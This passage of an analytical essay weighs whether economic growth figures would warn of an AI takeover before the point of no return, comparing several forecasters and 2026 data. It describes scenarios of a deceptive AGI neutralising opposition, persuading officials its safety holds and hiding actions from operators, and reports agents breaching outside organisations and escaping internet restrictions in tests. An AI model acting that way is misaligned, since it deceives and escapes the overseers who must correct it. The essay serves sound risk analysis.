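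Kokotajlo's point of no return can come while a government still has the legal and physical means to shut down every large data centre, if nobody can persuade it to. Scott Alexander uses a stricter definition in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He says people have passed the point when they would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity, either because the AI could do it immediately or because AIs control too much of government and the economy for people to change course. A situation in which nobody could persuade the government to act would probably meet Kokotajlo's definition well before it met Alexander's.

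Kokotajlo also allows that people may lose influence gradually, over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. A single date for the point of no return is then a simplification, and a planner has to choose it by deciding how much lost influence is too much. The usable window is the time from the publication of a signal to that date, and it is negative if the signal is published later.

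### The window when AI output triples each year

On the additive path, which comes from the discussion of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, AI output triples every year while human output grows by 3%. AI output is 97% of human output when the first one-year doubling begins. That percentage was lower by a factor of 3/1.03, or about 2.9, for each year before then. It was 10% about 2.1 years before the doubling began and 1% about 4.3 years before, when the world economy was growing at roughly 4% a year.

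On this path, the IMF would publish its first annual growth figure above 5%, which is 7.7%, in January, about 23 months before the one-year doubling. If people lose control when AI output reaches 10% of human output, they lose it about 25 months before the doubling, two months before the IMF publishes that figure. If they lose control when AI output reaches 1% of human output, they lose it before growth passes 5%.

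The table gives the usable window after the IMF's January estimate, in months, for several such thresholds. The last column uses the path on which AI output quadruples each year, which counts as fast under Christiano's test.

| AI output as a share of human output when people lose control | Usable window, AI output × 3 a year (slow) | Usable window, AI output × 4 a year (fast) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −28 | −23 |
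| 10% | −2 | −3 |
| 30% | 10 | 7 |
| 50% | 16 | 11 |

On the slow path, people still have time to intervene once growth accelerates only if they keep control until AI output passes about 12% of human output, or $12 trillion a year if human output is $100 trillion. The threshold for losing control shifts this window by years, while whether the takeoff counts as slow or fast shifts it by a few months.

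A government could do a little better by acting on quarterly figures. On the tripling path, the first quarter with an annual growth rate above 5% would have growth of about 5.5%, and the IMF would publish that figure about 35 months before the doubling. If people lose control at 10%, a government would have ten months to intervene, but only if it were willing to act on a single quarter's figure. At the other extreme, a government that waited for annual totals to confirm a complete four-year doubling could intervene only if it were still in control when AI output was about three times human output.

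This example uses AI's share of output only to mark time. Nobody claims that people lose control when AI reaches a certain share of the economy, and a system that its developer never sells could be dangerous while adding almost nothing to measured output. Kokotajlo's main argument is that AI's share of output is only loosely connected to when people lose control.

### Different abilities, different delays

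In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo treats faster growth and the point of no return, when people lose control, as separate effects of better AI. One set of abilities raises growth after a delay, and a possibly different set brings about the point of no return after its own delay. Anyone who expects the two events to happen together has to show that the abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

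His argument can be written as a sum with three terms. The head start is the time between the arrival of AI that can raise world growth and the arrival of AI that can end human control. The growth delay is the time from the arrival of the first kind of AI to the publication of a figure that shows its effect. The control delay is the time from the arrival of the second kind to the point of no return.

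usable window = head start + control delay − growth delay

Suppose growth-raising AI arrives three years before dangerous AI, and people lose control six months after dangerous AI appears. If the effect on growth takes five years to show in the statistics, people lose control a year and a half before it shows. If it takes two years, they still have a year and a half to intervene.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect a long growth delay and a short control delay. To speed up the world economy, companies must design new products and robots, test them, build factories and compete with established firms. Political and military campaigns can be quicker, and he notes that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. New AI abilities also tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is useless for replacing office workers, but a political faction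 might pay $365 million a year for a brilliant strategist.

He then lists ways people could lose control before growth rises. In some, an AI acts for itself. It may improve so quickly that it becomes able to do everything at about the same time, or it may win a political or military contest. It may also only need to neutralise its opposition, since it can then take its time. If its safety training was defective, it only has to help convince officials that the training worked, which plenty of respected people will already be saying.

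Other scenarios depend on human decisions. A company or government that dismisses the risk could use its AI to win the argument about it. Rival superpowers could keep their best systems off the market, so that technology that could speed up growth never does. Kokotajlo adds that destroying civilisation may be easier than enriching it. He counted dozens of actors who could already cause an existential catastrophe and none who could accelerate world growth. He also describes a "sonic boom" in research tools, in which each tool helps build the next so quickly that by the time one has raised growth above 3%, a much more dangerous successor exists.

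The implications for planners depend on the scenario. If superpowers are hoarding AI, their governments know and could still act, but no one else knows. If persuasion tools have wrecked public debate, a better economic statistic wouldn't help, because people would argue about it.

Kokotajlo thinks uncertainty favours his case, since a long list of scenarios makes it more likely that one of them happens before growth accelerates. Uncertainty does support his weaker claim that growth and the point of no return are only loosely connected. It can't support the stronger claim, in his later review of the essay, that the point of no return will probably come first, because wide uncertainty also makes it more likely that growth comes much earlier. The stronger claim depends on growth taking longer than a takeover, since a new technology has to spread through most of the world economy before it doubles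 world output, while a takeover could begin in one place.

He also makes an argument that does not depend on the delays. If the important abilities arrive together, AI goes from useless to able to do everything, with no earlier rise in growth as a warning. If they arrive separately, the ones that raise growth may come before or after the ones that end human control. Growth is therefore a useful warning only if the abilities arrive separately and the ones that raise growth come first.

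Davidson, who built his forecasts partly on growth, also warns in the *Takeoff speeds report* that economic signs may appear only long after developers have created dangerous capabilities. He describes an extreme case in which regulation keeps AI out of the economy until a misaligned AGI suddenly takes power by force.

But Davidson didn't think this was the most likely outcome. In January 2023 he estimated about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. To add $3 trillion, AI would have to automate only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expected it to be able to do more than 60% before it could disempower anyone. He also expected people to be trying hard both to make money from AI and to stop it from taking over.

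That leaves an 85% chance of some economic effect, but the chance that people will have time to intervene may be lower. On the tripling path, AI output reaches $3 trillion about 39 months before the one-year doubling. The first abnormal annual figure comes out 16 months after AI output reaches that level. People could lose control during those 16 months, and Davidson's condition would still hold.

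### The precedent of European conquest

Kokotajlo's historical example is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Rulers elsewhere could do little to reverse this. Yet the Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and growth in world output picked up strongly only around 1850. Christiano once described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would take between 18 months and 15 years.

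Christiano raised an objection to this precedent that Kokotajlo says he takes seriously. According to the debate below the essay, growth was already rising by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700, and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. The world's population grew by 0.09%, 0.18% and 0.41% a year over the same periods. Even Britain's 0.14% was fast by ancient standards. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, but the usual rough estimates suggest it grew about 50-fold.

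Kokotajlo answered with data in which world output growth rose from 0.12% a year in the first half of the seventeenth century to 0.40% in the second. He had chosen 1700 because that was about when an observer could first have recognised a faster era, and by then the point of no return had already passed. He conceded that the example is weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between growth and the loss of control. He also agreed that the output of the most advanced country is a better guide than world output, since growth would probably accelerate there first.

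The concession weakens the precedent but does not reverse it. The Aztec empire fell in 1521, when world growth was a small fraction of 1% a year on either set of figures. Historians can see an acceleration from 0.09% to 0.18% by comparing whole centuries, but no government could have detected it in time to act on it. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying on the analogy, partly because it is unclear what event in that history would correspond to losing control of an AI.

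### When the economic and strategic verdicts differ

Kokotajlo would define slow takeoff by the conditions that make it easier to respond. In a slow takeoff, small failures would have given people something to learn from before the point of no return, and many more people would be worried by then. The important AIs would be of different kinds, and several projects would be near the frontier. The world would already be strange, with many important things happening quickly. He admits that this definition is imprecise, but he would rather sharpen it than use a precise one that misses what matters.

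*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* describes a takeoff that is slow by this standard and fast by Christiano's. Profitable AI systems appear years before any AI that could take over, so the public is alarmed, many companies compete and there are plenty of warning incidents. But the world takes several years to adopt each new technology. A deceptive AGI can take over much faster, because it only has to neutralise its opponents. People lose control while output is still growing at 3%. By the time the robots and self-driving cars of a few years earlier are common enough to affect growth, much more powerful technology has overtaken them, and growth leaps to 300%.

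In his opposite case, a government and a leading technology company take over the country's major computing centres, scale up existing designs and quickly produce a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It is worse than people at recognising and handling objects, but better at science and at predicting human behaviour. It neutralises its opposition, perhaps by convincing the government that certain safeguards are enough. World output then doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, because the AGI is too expensive to transform the economy quickly and has to work around its restrictions.

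The price makes this case fairly coherent. One copy thinking around the clock would cost about $88 million a year, so a million copies would cost $88 trillion, most of the world's output. A large state could easily afford a few dozen copies, which would cost a few billion dollars. This takeoff is slow under the four-year criterion, and the warning could look generous when counted from onset, but the whole four-year doubling happens after people have lost control.

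### No signal at all

Yudkowsky expects even less warning from economic data. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he said he mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until everyone dies within seconds, with no period of extremely fast growth for people to observe. Whether Christiano's criterion applies to this outcome depends on what counts as output. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also notes that an AI that rebuilt the solar system in a few days would double output within a year if what it made for itself were counted. Yudkowsky was happy to count it and to argue that no four-year doubling would come first.

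His reason is that regulation and habit hold back growth more than a shortage of clever ideas does. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but approval then takes months. Perfect machine translation would not remove the other barriers to trade and migration. If AI learned to build houses, the planning rules that stop people from building them would stop AI too. He described an economy that rewards cleverness only when it is enough to get around the rules, as it was with Bitcoin after governments had shut down an earlier digital currency. On this view, the first AI able to overcome those barriers would also be able to take over.

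Yudkowsky also argues that a few people at the edge of much larger fields built the Wright brothers' aircraft and the first nuclear reactor, and that no earlier version of either did a tenth as much. He expects the AI that ends human control to be a similar prototype, well ahead of anything on sale. The company that built it might also be able to use it to make a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before the company could get approval to sell the car.

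He doesn't expect smaller incidents to provide the missing warning. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions would behave well because it would expect its operators to catch it, while one that could hide everything would act against them. Alexander disagrees in *My AI Opinions*, giving a 50% chance of a frightening AI disaster or near-disaster before the point of no return. He argues that most AIs should expect their makers to replace them long before they could win, so even a rational AI that wanted to cause harm might try early and fail.

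Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained why they thought the four-year criterion was much less than 30% likely to hold. He listed the conditions that would all have to be met, and Yudkowsky endorsed the list. Output must at some point double within a year. Before that, researchers must be able to build AI that can double the economy without ending the world, and must choose to build it. They must not reach superintelligence within four years, either with that AI's help or by another route. Businesses must then use the AI for a wide range of large gains, and regulators must let them.

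Long lists of conditions can mislead because they make almost anything look unlikely. Bensinger's list has six conditions, not counting the eventual one-year doubling. If they were independent and each had an 80% chance, the chance of all six holding would be 26%, or 53% if each had a 90% chance. But they are not independent. AI that could double the world economy would be enormously profitable, so researchers would be more likely to build it, firms to adopt it and at least some governments to permit it.

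The list is more persuasive on timing. If AI good enough to transform the economy arrives only two years before superintelligence, there is no time for output to double over four years unless growth was already rising. In an interview with Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo argued that AGI could arrive by 2029. If output grows by 3% in 2026, it would have to grow by about 25% a year for the next three years to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2029. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon therefore tend to go with fast takeoff under Christiano's test. Kokotajlo once put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70% on an intuitive definition and at about 85% on the output definition, citing Bensinger's reasons.

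### Growth first

Christiano answers that companies will deploy useful systems rather than keep them in the laboratory. In an essay that he and Yudkowsky discuss passage by passage, he accepts that current AI is slow to deploy, but expects very powerful AI to be fast to deploy and the systems in between to take an intermediate time. In a later conversation that Kokotajlo reports, Christiano argued that AI products will have far shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Companies would then have months to years to use each generation before a substantially better one arrived. On this view, the growth delay in the sum above shrinks as AI improves, while the head start is still measured in years.

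On regulation, he listed things that AI could help people make in large quantities, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He accepted that some governments would forbid this but thought it unlikely that all would. That is a fair reply, but a single willing country would have to grow very fast to move the world figure. If it produced a quarter of world output and the rest of the world kept growing at 3%, it would have to grow by 31% a year to bring world growth to 10%. Its own national accounts would show the change far earlier, so they are worth watching.

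Christiano also rejects the lone prototype scenario. He says individual projects often leap ahead, but the best system in a field that attracts huge investment rarely does, because many teams have already taken the easy gains. He argues that if some AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done so in a month and would have taken off first. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. Its impact might then double in roughly a year, and he sees no reason why the doubling should take seconds.

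But Christiano's own illustration of the last stage leaves little time to intervene. Once AI has doubled the speed of all AI research, he said, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three, and so on, which adds up to a year. Governments have to wait about that long for one annual growth figure, so any usable time to intervene has to come earlier, while AI is helping researchers but has not yet doubled their speed.

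When the two men looked for a prediction to bet on, Christiano proposed that world output would grow by 10% in some year "before doom". He called that very likely but said it might come too late to be helpful. On the tripling path, the first annual figure above 10% is 16%, and the IMF would publish it 11 months before the one-year doubling. If people lose control when AI output reaches 10% of human output, they would have lost it more than a year before the IMF published that figure. In that case, growth could still accelerate before doom, as Christiano expects, but too late to give a usable warning.

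He also described circumstances in which Yudkowsky would be right about speed. He thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. A long regulatory delay followed by a sudden release would be an example.

Yudkowsky's reply would apply even if people had time to intervene. Christiano expected that people would probably be "freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived, and Yudkowsky compared this with the response to Covid. The disease spread in fairly predictable waves, yet he complained that rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had enough doses for themselves. Governments may notice a signal, have time to act on it, and still respond in ways that do not reduce the risk.

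### Slow adoption as protection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the same slow adoption as Yudkowsky but reach the opposite conclusion. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because new methods have to become products, firms have to reorganise around those products, and caution and regulation slow adoption in dangerous settings. They expect people to keep control during that time by the means already used for other technologies, such as monitoring, audits and limits on what a system may do. More and more human work would consist of supervising AI.

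On this view the usable window is very long, but little of it comes from Christiano's criterion. If AI spreads over several decades, world output might never double in four years, let alone in one. Planners would have time to intervene because adoption was slow, and they would see AI's effects in particular industries long before those effects were dramatic in world output.

Alexander accepts that adoption is hard but doubts that it will take so long. In *My AI Opinions* he notes that personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs, and that AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. AI can also do much of the work that slows adoption, such as connecting itself to a company's systems and training the staff. Regulation is his main reason for expecting delay, though he points out that it has delayed even Waymo, the self-driving taxi company,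 by only about five years.

His estimates start from AGI, which he defines as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within three years of AGI and a 50% chance within ten. He gives the same chances, over the same periods, for reaching the point of no return. But he gives an even chance that AI will surpass the best human minds in 90% of fields within four years of AGI. On those medians, superhuman AI exists before AI is doing half of those jobs, so slow adoption protects people only if a system that few organisations use can't do much harm.

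Narayanan and Kapoor would say that an AI system can't, or can't easily, become too powerful for people to stop before the economy has widely adopted it. They distinguish intelligence from power, which depends on the money, machines and permissions that people give a system. Kokotajlo's example of a $10,000-an-hour AGI directly challenges their conclusion, because a government gives one system a great deal of power although the economy has not adopted it. Whether people can still intervene therefore depends largely on whether the few organisations with the best AI restrict what it may do, and slow adoption elsewhere does not ensure that they will.

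Alexander's most likely scenario has AGI in 2031, more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s, and growth going "vertical" between then and the early 2040s, with the point of no return at around the same time. Automation on that scale should push growth above 5% some years before the point of no return, so his scenario probably leaves a usable window while growth is abnormal but not yet explosive. A government that waited for growth of 100% a year would be acting at about the time when intervention could no longer change the outcome.

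### The assumptions behind each answer

The table puts each position in the terms of the sum above. The entries are rough because none of these writers uses those terms.

| Position | Head start of growth-raising AI | Growth delay | Control delay | Usable window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Uncertain, possibly years | Years | Short | Probably negative |
| Yudkowsky | Little or none | Longer than the time left | Almost none | None |
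| Christiano | Years | Shrinks as AI improves | Not the main issue | Positive, perhaps too short |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Not central to their case | Decades | Longer still, if people keep supervising AI | Very long |

Researchers can already measure part of the growth delay by tracking how long companies take to adopt each new generation of AI, and whether that time is falling faster than the interval between generations. If it is, Christiano's position gets stronger. If better models keep arriving before firms have absorbed the last ones, output will fall further behind what AI can do, as both Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky expect.

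The head start is harder to observe, because nobody knows how capable an AI must be to end human control. People who think the necessary abilities are scientific and technical, as Yudkowsky does, tend to expect them late and all at once. Anyone who thinks persuasion might be enough should expect the necessary abilities earlier, perhaps in systems that are mediocre at most paid work. Alexander calls persuasion the easiest route to the point of no return, and economic output would be least informative to a planner on that route.

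The deepest disagreement about the control delay is whether an AI system can take power that nobody has given it. If it can't, governments and companies determine how long the window for intervention lasts by choosing what they let AI do, and they can keep it open after growth has accelerated. If it can, the window may close inside a single company, while its best system has no customers and has added to world output only what the company spent on building it.

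## What moved first in 2025 and 2026, and which economic signals precede GDP

World output grew slightly more slowly than usual in 2026, even though the best AI systems improved quickly and the companies selling them multiplied their revenue. Companies and governments began to restrain AI development that year after security incidents, while the economic statistics showed nothing unusual. Anyone who wants an economic warning therefore has to watch indicators that change before GDP does. The main candidates are AI revenue, investment and real interest rates, all of which are hard to interpret.

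### World output stayed ordinary

The IMF expects world economic growth to slow from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026, then rise to 3.4% in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). War in the Middle East partly explains the slowdown. An IMF official said growth would have fallen to 2.5% if countries had not drawn down reserves, found other suppliers and cut their demand for oil. Strong AI investment also supported growth.

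A few economies that supply the AI industry grew much faster. The IMF forecast 10.7% growth for Taiwan in 2026, according to Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026). Taiwan and South Korea provide almost two-thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware, so Taiwan's boom mostly reflects other countries' orders for chips and is weak evidence about how much work AI does. The IMF also expects India to grow by 7%, so 5% growth in a single fast-growing country is not a sign of takeoff.

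*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reported that the economy of the United States, where AI investment is largest, grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. But it had also grown at 4% in the second quarter of 2025, and then at only 0.2% in the fourth. The government first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, then raised that by 0.9 percentage points a month later.

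AI investment accounts for some of that growth. US spending on computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026). The IMF still expects the US economy to grow by only 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, because the country imports much of the equipment it installs. Kiplinger's *The AI Boom Is Fueling The Economy* puts AI spending since 2023 at $2 trillion and projects that it will soon reach 3% to 5% of US GDP. If it were 4% of GDP and grew by 37% a year, it would add about 1.5 points to US growth before subtracting imports, or almost 0.4 points to world growth at market exchange rates.

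AI has also taken workers and materials from other industries. US home building fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, and construction of business premises other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. To the extent that AI investment displaces other investment, it adds less to total output than its size suggests.

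### What left its trend

AI capability moved first. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into one index, and found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that OpenAI model a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That is roughly the pace of the previous two years, so the faster growth that began in 2024 has continued.

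AI companies' revenue rose next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times its revenue a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

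Spending on data centres grew more slowly than revenue but from a far higher base. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% on 2025, according to a 2026 count by Tom's Hardware. The boom has also pushed up prices. The National Memo reports that prices of computers and related equipment, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter.

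AI adoption looks gradual when measured by the share of firms using it, but explosive when measured by spending. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in one year. Existing customers' spending grew about ninefold, judging by the retention figure in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). A fairly small group of firms is using far more AI, while most firms do not use it at all.

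| Measure | Change over about a year | Compared with its earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| World output | +3.1% (2026 forecast) | Slightly below |
| US output | +2.3% (2026 forecast) | No clear break |
| US firms using AI | 18% to 22% in eight months | Gradual rise |
| Price of computers in the US | +13% (annual rate) | Broke upwards after decades of decline |
| Capital spending by four large technology companies | +77% (planned) | Far faster than output |
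| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | More than fivefold | Still very fast, but slowing in late 2026 |
| Best score on Epoch's capability index | About 16 points | Steeper since 2024, steady since then |

### AI revenue and the additive model

In the additive model, a takeoff counts as fast if AI output grows more than about 3.2-fold a year. When explaining the model in the discussion of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano guessed that AI revenue was growing two- to fourfold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than five times their total a year earlier. If revenue were a good measure of AI output, growth at that rate would count as a fast takeoff.

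The same figures give a rough date for AI output to pass 1% of world output. Revenue of $27 billion a quarter is $108 billion a year, or about 0.1% of a $100 trillion world economy. The table projects that revenue forward at several growth rates, assuming that the two companies' revenue is all AI output and that human output grows by 3% a year.

| Yearly growth factor of AI revenue | Revenue passes 1% of human output | First one-year doubling of world output begins |
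|---|---|---|
| 2 | End of 2029 | Never |
| 3 | September 2028 | End of 2032 |
| 4 | Spring 2028 | Early 2031 |
| 5 | January 2028 | Spring 2030 |

These dates illustrate the model and are not forecasts. The growth factor has already begun to fall. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47% the next quarter. If it kept growing 47% every quarter, it would still multiply by about 4.7 in a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI's quarterly performance was almost 20% below its own projections.

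Revenue also differs from the value added that GDP counts, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reported an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, so OpenAI spent about $21 billion in the quarter. Some of that presumably went to companies that rent out computers, and adding their sales to OpenAI's would count the same computing twice. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures aren't directly comparable either. According to the Russian-language *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

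Other errors make revenue understate AI output. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, and OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively, so the amount of work its systems do has probably grown faster than its sales. The two companies' revenue also leaves out AI that other firms sell or use internally.

The annualised "run rates" that journalists often quote are even weaker evidence. A run rate scales revenue from a recent short period, often a month, up to a full year, and no auditor has to check it. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Later reports gave about $50 billion for the same month. If revenue triples each year, that discrepancy equals about four months of growth. Anthropic's first prospectus left its run-rate figure blank.

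### The interventions of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic had found that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and it suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

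In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It followed two months of such incidents and public calls by AI executives for a slower pace.

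None of these decisions followed a change in economic growth. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter, and the Commerce Department did not publish its first third-quarter estimate until a month after the accord.

Development continued in the meantime. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to slow the release of new capabilities, but Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. It released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra the same month.

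### Does the record favour Christiano or his critics?

Christiano's supporters can point out that AI well short of superintelligence already earns more than $100 billion a year and causes visible trouble, which people noticed and reacted to before any AI was powerful enough to take over. This fits the broad pattern he expected, in which weaker systems change things before the strongest ones arrive. But he also expected output to be a good indicator of those changes, and output has not moved. Growth is nowhere near the rate of perhaps 50% a year that he described for the period shortly before the most powerful systems arrive. If such systems appeared in the next couple of years, the takeoff would almost certainly be fast by his test.

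Kokotajlo's argument fits the interventions better. The conditions he would use to define slow takeoff, such as widespread worry and small failures that people can learn from, held to some degree in 2026, while GDP showed no sign of takeoff. A government that had waited for growth above 5% before acting would not have signed any accord.

Yudkowsky was also right that useful AI could leave GDP almost unchanged, but his view of warnings has less support. He expected AIs to behave well while their operators could still catch them, but in July a large group of agents misbehaved and investigators found out. He could reply that those agents were not capable enough to plan around discovery, so their behavior is weak evidence about more capable AIs. The short pauses and the voluntary accord also fit his expectation that people would respond to warnings without reducing the danger much.

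The flat GDP figures are much weaker evidence about which kind of takeoff is coming than they seem. If AI output is 0.1% of world output and triples each year, it adds only about 0.2 percentage points to growth over the next year, even though this path ends in a takeoff that counts as slow by Christiano's test. All sides should therefore have expected ordinary growth in 2026. The stronger lesson is for policy, because people had good reasons to intervene before any could have shown up in GDP.

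A commenter on the post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* notes that GDP did not track the replacement of typists by computers either, and suggests asking which measures would have shown it.

### AI revenue as a share of world output

Revenue would give the clearest economic warning ahead of GDP if AI output kept growing at a steady rate. On the tripling path, AI output passes 1% of human output about 28 months before the IMF first publishes an annual growth figure above 5%. Companies report revenue quarterly, usually within a couple of months, so a planner would still have about two years' warning. That warning disappears if the planner waits for AI output to reach 10% of human output, which happens only about two months before the IMF figure.

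AI revenue reaching 1% of output would not prove that a takeoff was coming, because large industries often pass that size and then stop growing quickly. The growth rate matters more than the share. If revenue doubled every year, it would pass 1% at the end of 2029 but never produce a one-year doubling of output. If it quadrupled every year, it would produce one within three years of passing 1%. A planner would need to watch both the share and the growth rate, and a few good or bad quarters could change the forecast.

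Revenue would also miss the cases that worry Kokotajlo most, in which a company or government keeps its best system to itself, or an AI earns little but is good at persuasion.

### Investment

Companies have to buy chips and build data centres before they can sell much AI work, so investment should rise before output does. Investment did rise in 2025 and 2026, while output growth stayed ordinary. Nobody yet knows how long the gap between the two will last, because the productivity gains that would end it have not arrived. The IMF said that whether AI demand will lead to faster productivity growth "remains to be seen", according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026).

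Investment could give a false alarm in a bubble, when companies spend heavily on data centres that never pay for themselves. The IMF considered a scenario in which disappointing AI results cut US share prices by 20% and leave world growth 1.1% below its main forecast by 2028. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that even the main forecast assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate, so a planner who treated investment as a reliable signal in 2026 would have been disagreeing with the IMF.

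Dollar spending also overstates growth in computing power when chip prices are rising, as they were in 2026. It doesn't capture progress from better algorithms, which let a company do more with the computers it already has. It could miss a secret project small enough to fit into an ordinary data-centre budget.

### Real interest rates

Investors who expect a takeoff have reasons to act long before it happens, so long-term interest rates might reveal their expectations. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise sharply if investors expect either explosive growth or human extinction. People who expect to become much richer or to die soon have less reason to save, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

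The simplest form of this reasoning is a standard formula in economics:

r = ρ + θg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how impatient people are, and g is the expected growth rate of consumption. θ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of death from a catastrophe. If θ is 2, one more percentage point of expected growth raises real rates by two points. An extra percentage point of yearly extinction risk raises them by one point.

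Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to come before higher growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Chow and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation and that the data points overlap. They found similar results using survey forecasts of inflation from 89 countries. They consider share prices a worse guide because faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them, and because the risk of extinction lowers share prices.

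Bond prices could lead GDP by decades, since a 30-year bond reflects expectations 30 years ahead, and they change every day with no publication delay. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first set out the idea in an online post, where they noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

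Low rates are weaker evidence than this suggests, because the formula assumes that investors are confident about the future. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that the money from a 30-year bond will be worthless to them because they will be dead or extremely rich. They will pay about 10% less for the bond, which raises its yield by only 0.35 percentage points. Even a 50% chance raises it by only about 2.3 points. So investors could take transformative AI seriously without moving long-term rates by more than ordinary events do.

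#### Yields in 2026

Long-term interest rates rose in 2026. By August the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was around 3%, close to an 18-year high (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). The nominal yield on 10-year bonds later reached 5.34%, the highest since 2002.

Most of this rise in yields had other causes. The US government is borrowing about 6% of GDP a year, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September for the first time in three years. Yields also moved closely with oil prices, as Mint's *The robust US economy powers through rate increases and rising bond yields* reported. AI companies' borrowing pushed yields up too, because it gave investors more bonds to choose from, which raises yields whether or not anyone expects a takeoff. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared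 with $108 billion in all of 2025.

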